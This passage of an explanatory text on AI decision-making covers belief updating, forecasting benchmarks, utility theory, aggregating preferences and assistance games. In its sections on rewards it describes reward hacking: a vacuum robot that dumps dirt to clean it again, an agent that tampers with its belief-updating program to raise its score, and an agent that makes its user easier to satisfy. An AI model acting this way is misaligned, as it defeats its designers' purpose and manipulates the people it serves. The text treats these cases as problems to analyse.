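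Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. In terms of the Bayes filter, the model predicts confidently and then gives the observation too little weight. The model succeeded more often when they added a correct description of the current state to its input, so at least some of the failures came from incorrect beliefs rather than an inability to choose the next action.

The remedy is to have the model write down what it expects, compare this with what it observes, and then rewrite its belief. Across three household and science benchmarks, prompting a large model, DeepSeek V3.2, to do this without training it raised success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points, while training small models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters to do it raised them by 10.4 points. The gains were 9.2 points on unfamiliar tasks and 6.8 on familiar ones. Extra thinking alone does not explain them, because in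 one comparison on ALFWorld, repeated reflection used more text than the new method but succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the new method.

Wang and colleagues caution that the method may become unstable when observations are noisy or ambiguous. In their knife example the observation is reliable, so the agent should believe it at once. In the tiger problem, an agent that is 97% sure and hears one contrary report should drop only to 85%. The weighting step in the Bayes filter uses the reliability of the observation to calculate how far the agent should shift its belief, while a written comparison leaves this to the model's judgement.

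## Forecasting the results of one's own actions

A belief state describes what the world might be like now. To compare policies, an agent also has to forecast what would happen if it followed each one. A projection is a probability distribution over future courses of events, given that the agent follows a stated policy. For example, an agent at the tiger's doors might project that if it listens until one side leads by two reports, it will have a 97% chance of finding the reward and a 3% chance of finding the tiger.

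### Ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026), a test of AI forecasting, distinguishes three kinds of forecast. An ordinary forecast gives the probability that an event Y will happen, written P(Y). A conditional forecast gives the probability of Y if X turns out to be true, P(Y | X). A causal forecast gives the probability of Y if someone makes X true, P(Y | do(X)).

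Conditional and causal forecasts can differ when X and Y have a common cause. Suppose that on 20% of evenings a person is coming down with a cold without knowing it. An infected person craves and drinks ginger tea 80% of the time, and an uninfected person 10% of the time. The tea lowers an infected person's chance of being ill the next morning from 90% to 80%. An uninfected person has a 5% chance of being ill with or without the tea.

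| Forecast | What it asks | With tea | Without tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Will this person be ill tomorrow? | 20.4% overall | 20.4% overall |
| Conditional | How likely is illness once we learn whether the person drank tea? | 55% | 9.5% |
| Causal | How likely is illness if somebody else decides whether the person drinks tea? | 20% | 22% |

The conditional forecast makes the tea look terrible because two thirds of the people who drink it are already infected, compared with about one in twenty of those who don't. The causal forecast keeps the infection rate at 20% in both cases, so any difference between them comes from the tea. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives a political example. A bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue after it, so an opposition victory can predict a bad economy without causing one.

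Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act using conditional forecasts, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's measure of desirability does, while causal decision theorists use causal forecasts. Evidential decision theorists can still argue for drinking the tea, because the person has noticed the craving. If the infection affects the choice only through that craving, the person already knows that the chance of infection is two thirds, and drinking the tea provides no further evidence. Both methods then give a 55% chance of illness with the tea and 62% without it. The methods still differ when an act is evidence of something the agent can't detect any other way.

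The distinction rarely comes up in work on POMDPs because the agent chooses its action using only its history (and perhaps a random number), so it can't learn anything about the hidden state from its choice that it couldn't already infer from its history. But a spectator who doesn't know that history and sees the agent open the right-hand door should conclude that the tiger is probably on the left, although opening the door did not put it there.

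### Assumptions about later choices

If an agent starts from even odds and listens now, its chance of meeting the tiger depends on what it does afterwards. If it opens a door after a single report, it meets the tiger 15% of the time and scores −7.5 points on average. If it keeps listening until one side leads by two reports, it meets the tiger 3% of the time and scores about 4.0 on average (counting up to the first door, without discounting). If it never opens a door, it never meets the tiger. The agent therefore can't assign a value to listening without an assumption about its later choices, which a policy supplies.

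The probability of a course of events depends partly on the agent's policy. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, writes this probability as a product. Each step contributes the probability that the agent chooses the action under its policy, the probability that the action leads to the next state, and the probability of the observation in that state. Suppose the tiger is on the left, and the agent hears it there twice and then opens the right-hand door. This course of events has a probability of 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.36, under the policy of waiting for a lead of two reports, but zero under the policy of opening a door after one report.

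### Simulating the future step by step

There are usually too many possible courses of events to list, but an agent can sample them. To simulate one, it draws a starting state from its belief, looks up the action its policy prescribes, and draws the next state and observation from its model. It adds the action and observation to the simulated history, then repeats from the policy lookup until it reaches the horizon. After 1,000 such runs, the share in which an event happens estimates the event's probability, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

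More runs reduce this sampling error, but they don't correct a faulty model. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and permanent. Its chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy the chance would be 61%, and at 99.9% it would be 95%. Small errors in a rate also compound. If a city grows by 2% a year and the model assumes 3%, its forecast is 1% too high after one year and 63% too high after fifty.

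Real errors may grow more slowly or more quickly than this. Some disappear, as when the tiger moves to a random door and earlier mistakes about its position stop mattering. Others cause further errors, because they can take the simulation into situations where the model is less accurate.

In Lee and colleagues' June test, language models read a report on a game of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which several civilisations compete, and forecast quantities such as the number of cities a civilisation would have. Their average error was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns ahead as at 30. Some of that increase is unavoidable because the distant future is harder for anyone to predict. In a November paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) removed this part by continuing each saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers and subtracting the error that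 even a forecast of the true probabilities would have. The remaining error still more than doubled between 30 and 150 turns ahead. The models answered directly instead of simulating the game turn by turn, so this is evidence that their distant forecasts are worse, but not that their errors compound as the arithmetic describes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so that 70% of the events it considers 70% likely take place. Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster that gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster that says 80% on a third of days and 5% on the rest is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 80% and 5% of those days respectively, and its forecasts are much more helpful for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

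The Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21, and the more informative one does better, with 0.085. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when f equals q. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability. Nobody knows q for real events, but Lee and colleagues can estimate it from their 1,000 replays and so measure the second term directly.

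A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose an agent should be 85% sure where the tiger is. Believing 97% or 73% worsens its expected Brier score by the same 0.0144. At 73% it still makes the right choice, which is to listen again, but at 97% it opens a door and loses an average of 6.5 points.

Errors about rare events also make little difference to a Brier score, although a rare disaster can decide which policy is best. In a city-building game, Lee and colleagues asked 24 language models about events with a true probability of at most 5%. The true average was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. An agent using these forecasts would put too much effort into guarding against disasters. In Freeciv, the models instead underestimated growth. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but at 150 turns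 ahead they exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same problem outside games, in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States, where the figure was 82.3% at 20 weeks ahead.

### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute announced this in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports results from the institute's test on real events. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (one-sided p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets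 and similar platforms. The institute cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that a fixed past result does not show how well superforecasters would do in a live competition. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated little, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also said that many questions had little to do with the unfamiliar situations decision-makers ask about, and that the AI systems might be copying market prices. Forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions.

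Most systems on the ForecastBench leaderboard did no better than copying the price they were shown, although this does not show that they copied it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price ForecastBench supplied. 442 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on a 100-point scale without the price and 68.1 with it, where always answering 50% would score 50. But Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market if only those two are tested, which Dominus considers fair because other people had already singled them out. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, but merely copying the market would not have been enough to beat it.

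Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running live tournaments. In the second quarter of 2025, its professional forecasters led a team of the best AI systems by 20 points a question. In spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points over 297 scored questions, and Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of 4.87 points to an AI lead of 2.37. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals finished the summer 0.26 points a question ahead of a team of the ten best systems (two-sided p = 0.935), so the data give no reason to think either side was better, though they do not prove that the two were equal. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system that summer.

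### Forecasting the effects of an action

These results are mostly about events the forecaster will not influence. An agent choosing a policy has to forecast what would follow from each option, and the evidence that AI systems can do this is weaker. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander in November 2026 that AI systems were probably still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

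Real events can settle a conditional question only if the condition comes true. They never fully settle a causal question, because a city that hires more police will not find out what its crime rate would have been without them. However, a forecaster can build a causal forecast from conditional ones. In the tea example, the forecaster can estimate the risk with and without tea separately for infected and uninfected people, then weight the two groups by their shares of the population, 20% and 80%. This gives the correct risks of 20% with tea and 22% without it. The method works only if the forecaster thinks to account for infection. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

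The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv because a researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play both versions forward. Lee and colleagues tried this in June by switching a civilisation to a republic or giving it 500 gold, but they described the results as demonstrations rather than a full test.

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the same game in October. Eleven language models forecast the effects of changes to, for example, a civilisation's treasury, cities or attitudes to its rivals. On the test's scale, an exact forecast scores 1 and a forecast of no effect scores 0. Nine of the models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have scored higher by forecasting no effect. Random differences between two runs of a game limit even a forecaster with complete knowledge to about 0.39, but they can't explain a negative score.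 Li and colleagues also made placebo changes that should have had little or no relevant effect, and the models revised their forecasts as much for these as for real changes. Most models still predicted the direction of real effects better than chance.

In November, Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with conditional forecasts. They asked 24 models about a Freeciv game, revealed one true fact about what happened next, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used how often similar events happened in other games. No model beat the corresponding baseline on ordinary questions with uncertain outcomes either, so the problem is partly with Freeciv rather than with conditional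 forecasts. The models also saw only a written report, while the replays started from the complete saved game. Lee and colleagues asked for the lowest available reasoning settings.

An agent can decide whether to take an action that uses no resources if it knows only the direction of the effect. An agent that must choose between building a library and building a wall also needs to know the size of each effect.

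The models did better when the mechanism was familiar. Lee and colleagues simulated epidemics among 5,000 people and had the models forecast how many would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% received a vaccine. All 23 models included in the comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat the standard textbook equations for an epidemic, which used only the information in the report.

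### Whether acting well requires forecasting

An agent can also learn what to do without learning to predict what will happen. At the tiger's doors, it could try opening a door after a lead of one, two or three reports, play many games with each policy, and keep the one with the highest average score, without ever estimating how reliable its hearing is. Researchers call this model-free learning because the agent doesn't learn a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* requires only that a world model capture the properties relevant to its purpose. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour is possible without such models because the world is its own best model.

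Model-free learning adapts slowly when goals change. If the prize rises from 10 points to 1,000, opening a door at even odds is worth 450 points on average. An agent with a model can work this out immediately, but one that has only stored its best policy will keep listening until new experience corrects it.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must learn a model of its environment. They infer the agent's expectations from its choices. Suppose a robot's attempts to move east succeed 90% of the time. It can achieve its goal by pressing a red button and then succeeding in at most *k* of its next 100 attempts, or by pressing a blue button and then succeeding in more than *k*. A robot that is good at achieving goals presses blue when *k* is small and red when *k* is large. A perfect one switches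 at *k* = 90, so its choices alone reveal the success rate. Richens and colleagues show how to recover every transition probability in this way.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must handle goals made up of as many as *n* successive subgoals, and its chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The error in a recovered probability *p* is then at most

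√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When *p* is 0.9, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error bound is about 0.045. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the same agent's error could be almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore be very competent by this definition and still know almost nothing about an unlikely disaster. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with one fixed task either, such as the five-node controller for the tiger problem, so it is compatible with Brooks's view of simpler agents. The theorem shows only that the policy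 contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments with hidden states (POMDPs), provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its first choice, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false, and that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. Most agents in POMDPs discount later rewards, so whether they must contain a model of what they cannot see is still open.

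## What makes an outcome desirable, and to whom

An agent that can forecast the results of each policy still can't choose a policy until it knows how desirable those results are. In the tiger problem, whoever set the rewards made opening the tiger's door ten times as bad as opening the other door is good. A person's choices between gambles can show whether that ratio matches their own preferences.

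### Measuring utility with gambles

Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. The simplest kind, ordinal utility, records only the order of a person's preferences, so averaging it can mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now looks better than the first.

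An agent that compares averages needs interval utility, which measures how far apart outcomes are as well as ranking them. Suppose a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, we can find the utility of Bangkok by offering the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the odds. The person might take Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is 50%, take the lottery when it is 90%, and have no preference when it is 75%. The utility of Bangkok is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75.

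The same method works for the tiger. If walking away is worth 0, a person with the standard rewards would be indifferent between leaving and opening a door when the chance of the prize is about 91%, since 0.91 × 10 is roughly 0.09 × 100. Someone who requires a 99.9% chance before opening a door treats the tiger as 999 times as bad as the prize is good.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences meet four conditions if and only if some utility function always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries (completeness), and the rankings must not go in circles (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing the same chance of a third prize into two lotteries must not reverse the preference between them (independence).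 The case for maximising expected utility depends partly on whether a reasonable person has to meet these conditions.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Amsterdam could equally be set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. Calling one city twice as desirable as another is therefore meaningless, but on either scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two people could give identical answers even if one finds the three holidays range from terrible to wonderful and the other finds them all rather bad.

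### Outcomes and propositions

In Savage's theory, utility belongs to outcomes, and an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. The value of an act *f* is the sum of P(s) u(f(s)) over all states. Each outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, so if the agent likes lemonade more on hot days, the outcome must be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some of these acts are impossible, such as one that gives the agent "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

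Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by attaching desirability to propositions, which are statements that may be true or false. "It will rain" is a proposition, and so is "I will drink tea". To find the desirability of a proposition *p*, divide it into mutually exclusive ways it could come true, p₁, p₂ and so on, and take the average:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p)

Suppose a gardener values light rain at 5 and a storm at −20. If 90% of rain is light and the rest is storms, the desirability of rain is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. If the share of storms rises to 30%, desirability falls to −2.5, although the gardener's tastes have not changed.

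Because the probabilities are conditional on *p*, the formula evaluates an act such as drinking the ginger tea by conditional rather than causal forecasts. Preferences also reveal less about an agent's beliefs under Jeffrey's theory than under Savage's. Preferences that meet Savage's conditions fit only one set of probabilities, but under Jeffrey's theory an agent's preferences can fit several sets, which may differ even on which of two events is more likely.

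### Rewards, histories and the designer's purpose

In a POMDP, the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, but not every preference has this form. Someone who wants a robot to inspect each floor once values a second visit to the fifth floor less than the first, so the state has to record which floors the robot has already inspected. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) instead assigns utilities to whole sequences of states, without assuming that these utilities are sums of rewards.

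Adding a constant to the utility of every history doesn't change which policy is best, but adding a constant to the reward at every step can. Suppose the tiger problem ends when the agent opens a door, and we add 2 points to every reward. Listening now gains a point instead of losing one, so with a long horizon and no discounting, the agent will put off opening a door until the last step.

Rewards can also differ from what the designer wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The designer wanted a clean floor, but the robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up. An agent need not represent either the rewards or what the designer wants. The five-node controller for the tiger problem contains only actions and arrows, though its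 designer used the rewards to work out which arrows to draw.

### Rewards for believing

When the agent can't see the state, it plans with the average reward over its belief:

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a)

Kaelbling and colleagues remark that, strangely, the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. An agent that is 97% sure where the tiger is scores 6.7 for opening the other door, whether or not it is right. This is harmless if the agent computes its belief from a correct model, because it is then right as often as it expects to be, so its average score equals its average reward.

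Such an agent can't expect to improve its situation just by changing its belief. If it starts from even odds, one report moves its probability that the tiger is on the left to either 85% or 15%, and the average is still 50%. Listening is useful only because it helps the agent choose a door.

Now suppose that, by giving up one point, the agent can alter the program that updates its belief so that it always reports certainty that the tiger is on the left. If the agent's score comes from that program, opening the right-hand door then scores 10, for a total of 9, while waiting for a lead of two reports scores only about 4. But the odds are really still even, so tampering and then opening a door loses 46 points on average. An agent that forecasts actual rewards from its present, unaltered belief will foresee this loss and leave the program alone, while one that maximises the program's future output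 will tamper with it.

This problem arises when a robot's model omits the effect of blocking a sensor, or when the robot can change the estimator itself. If the model is correct, blocking the sensor is not enough. A cleaning robot that covers its camera sees no dirt, but its model predicts that a covered camera shows no dirt in clean and dirty rooms alike, so its belief about the room stays the same.

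### Several attributes

Most outcomes are good in some ways and bad in others. A common approach is to score each attribute separately, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose work in the 1970s became the standard treatment of such trade-offs, set out when this is valid. With two attributes, one can test it by offering a person a choice between two 50-50 gambles. In the first, both attributes turn out well or both turn out badly. In the second, exactly one turns out well, and chance decides which. Each attribute has the same chance of turning out well in both gambles, so a person whose utilities simply add up must be indifferent between them.

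Suppose a customer gives a parcel that arrives quickly and intact a utility of 1, a slow but intact one 0.6, and a broken one 0 at any speed. An even chance of quick and intact or slow and broken has an expected utility of 0.5, while an even chance of quick but broken or slow but intact has 0.3. Separate weights for speed and intactness can't represent this customer, because adding them would give both gambles the same value. The formula needs an interaction, such as 0.6 for an intact parcel plus 0.4 if it is also quick. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note the same limitation in attempts to measure well-being by trading pleasure against achievement, which depend on each contributing independently.

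### Several people

The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem applies a similar comparison to people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple is worth 0.6 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth 0.8 to Bob. Let *x* be the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a moral scale where bananas for both is 1 and coconuts for both is 0. We can find *x* by comparing two ways of using a coin toss.

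| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Opposite luck | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Suppose Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Their luck may be shared, so that both or neither get coconuts, or opposite, so that exactly one does. Each person's chances are the same either way, and Harsanyi assumes that if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. Suppose also that two coconuts are worth 0, and that a banana for one person and a coconut for the other is worth 0.5, whoever gets the banana. If an apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry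 for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.4. Opposite luck is therefore worth the average of these, 0.35. Shared luck is worth 0.5*x*, where *x* is the value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, so *x* is 0.7. In general, Harsanyi's assumption implies that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities if individual and moral rankings both meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

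The theorem does not determine the weights. The figure of 0.5 was a moral judgement about Ann and Bob, and their choices between gambles could not have provided it. Some critics also reject the independence condition for moral rankings. A parent with one treat may think tossing a coin is better than giving the treat to Ann, even if the parent does not mind which child gets it.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities measured by gambles may not be amounts of well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, so adding utilities is not the same as adding well-being, and utilitarians want to add well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi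 by denying that well-being has precise quantities independent of such measurements. Calling one box twice the size of another is similarly unclear until somebody decides whether to measure height or volume. On this view, gambles are a reasonable way to define quantities of well-being, but not the only one.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 27, instead of 20 from sharing it equally. A robot that looked at the cake and then applied fixed weights could not follow this policy. To follow it, the robot has to multiply each person's weight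 by the probability they gave to what it observes. If the weights start equal, a red cake gives Alice nine times Bob's weight. However, Alice and Bob both favour the policy because at least one of them is wrong about the probabilities. If the two colours are in fact equally likely, each will get only 15 on average.

Different attitudes to time cause a related difficulty. Suppose one person discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step and another by 0.5, and in three steps the agent can give 10 points to the patient person or 20 to the impatient one. Discounted to today, those gifts are worth 7.3 and 2.5, so the agent plans to help the patient person. If it starts discounting afresh three steps later, it compares 10 with 20 and helps the impatient person instead. To keep to its plan, it must account for how much time has passed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences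 Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues more generally that combining such objectives requires rewards that depend on the history as well as the current step.

### Values that resist comparison, and preferences that change

A person may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. The person need not be indifferent, because they might still be unable to say even if a third person would also learn to read. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires an answer. Most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, require only that the person could fill in the missing rankings without contradiction.

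*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists replacing a single utility with a range as one option. Suppose a person can say only that meeting the tiger is worth somewhere between −100 and −1,000. If the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, opening a door is better than walking away only if meeting the tiger is no worse than about −320, so the range leaves the two options unranked. If the agent is 99.9% sure, opening a door is better throughout the range. The agent still needs another rule for choosing between unranked options.

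Preferences also change over time and between situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct them from reasons and values, and that a general-purpose assistant should therefore follow agreed standards for a good assistant instead of trying to match its user's preferences. People would have to negotiate those standards, which is difficult. But an agent scored on how satisfied a person is later has an incentive to make that person easier to satisfy, much as an agent scored on its own beliefs can raise its score by tampering with them. Scoring the agent only on the person's present preferences removes that incentive, but it also ignores anything the person learns.

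### Learning what a person wants

An agent can treat a person's preferences as a hidden part of the state and hold a belief about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. A robot that sees someone making coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

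To learn from choices, the robot needs a model of how people choose. In a common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β U(c)), where U(c) is its expected utility. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether a person prefers coffee or tea, with the favourite worth 1 and the other drink 0. If the robot assumes that β is 1, it expects the person to pick the favourite 73% of the time, and each time the person chooses coffee, the odds that they prefer it grow by a factor of about 2.7. The robot is then 73% sure after one coffee and 95% sure after three. If it assumes that β is 3, it is 95% sure after one coffee.

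People can also choose actions to teach others what they value. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples whenever θ is below ⅓, a robot that sees two staples should consider all values between 0 and ⅓ equally likely. It should then act as if θ were the mean, ⅙, and make 90 staples, which have an expected value of 75.

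Now suppose that θ is 0.49. Making two staples is worth 1.02 to the human, and making one of each is worth 1. But if the robot responds to two staples by making 90 staples, and to one of each by making 50 of each, its response is worth 45.9 in the first case and 50 in the second. The human therefore does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. The robot did better when the simulated human deliberately visited several good areas than when the human went straight to the best one. The robot learned best when it assumed that the human was fairly but not perfectly rational, because a perfectly rational human would take the same route under many different reward functions.

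An assistance game is hard to solve because it reduces to a POMDP whose hidden states pair each state of the world with each possible reward function. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments used about ten or fewer possible reward functions, and describes a method for an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, but reports that full planning is still too slow to run while the robot is acting. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the human and the assistant to each learn a near-optimal policy in repeated games.

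When a robot serves several people, their incentive to teach it their preferences can become an incentive to mislead it. If the robot maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, a person who slightly prefers one option has a reason to act as if the alternatives were terrible. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which people must demonstrate their preferences by choosing options themselves. Misleading the robot then means accepting worse options for a while, so people have less reason to do it.

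### The missing model of human error

The coffee calculation works only because the robot assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. If β were −1, people would tend to choose what they like least, and three coffees would make the robot 95% sure that the person prefers tea. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A coffee drinker may like coffee and choose well, hate it and choose badly, or have no preferences and act from habit. Even knowing what the person would do in every situation would not show which explanation is correct.

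Favouring simple explanations does not help to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The most plausible account of a person may even be among the more complicated ones, because it has to describe each bias in detail. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine.

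Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs some assumptions it can't get from observation. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. One is that β is positive, which rules out the secret coffee hater. But this assumption doesn't account for systematic mistakes. If someone underestimates the traffic and arrives late every day, a robot that allows only for random error will conclude that they don't mind being late.

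In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid specifying people's errors in advance. They train a network to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards the person was pursuing. It came close to the best possible score on an earlier test with flawed behaviour, and on simulated robot-arm tasks it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method requires people to make the same kinds of mistakes later as in the training examples, and somebody must already know the rewards in those examples. Those rewards are easy to identify when the task is to pick up a block, but nobody has a list of correct rewards for choosing a career. The robot could ask the person instead, but an answer is also behaviour, and to learn from it the robot must assume that the person is sincere and knows what they want.

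## Combining probability with desirability

Once an agent has a projection for each policy and a utility for each course of events, it can compare policies by their expected utility. If π is a policy and *e* is a course of events that might follow from it, then

EU(π) = Σ P(e | π) U(e)

The sum covers every possible course of events up to the horizon. The expected-utility rule is to adopt the policy with the highest sum, or any of those tied for highest.

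Suppose the tiger problem ends when the agent first opens a door, and the agent does not discount future rewards. The agent has to decide how many more reports of the tiger it needs from one side than from the other before it opens the door with fewer reports.

| Lead required | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average number of listens | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
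| 3 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Waiting for a lead of three is best. It takes about 1.6 more listens than a lead of two, but meeting the tiger less often is worth 2.7 points. Waiting for a lead of four takes another 1.5 listens and reduces the risk by only half a point. In the endless, discounted version of the problem, the best controller stops listening at a lead of two because discounting reduces the value of later rewards.

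### A threshold for yes-or-no decisions

When there are only two actions and one uncertain event, the rule reduces to a single number. Suppose acting is right if the event happens and holding back is right if it doesn't. Acting needlessly costs c_FP (a false positive), and wrongly holding back costs c_FN (a false negative). If the event has probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) c_FP and holding back has an expected cost of p c_FN. The two are equal at

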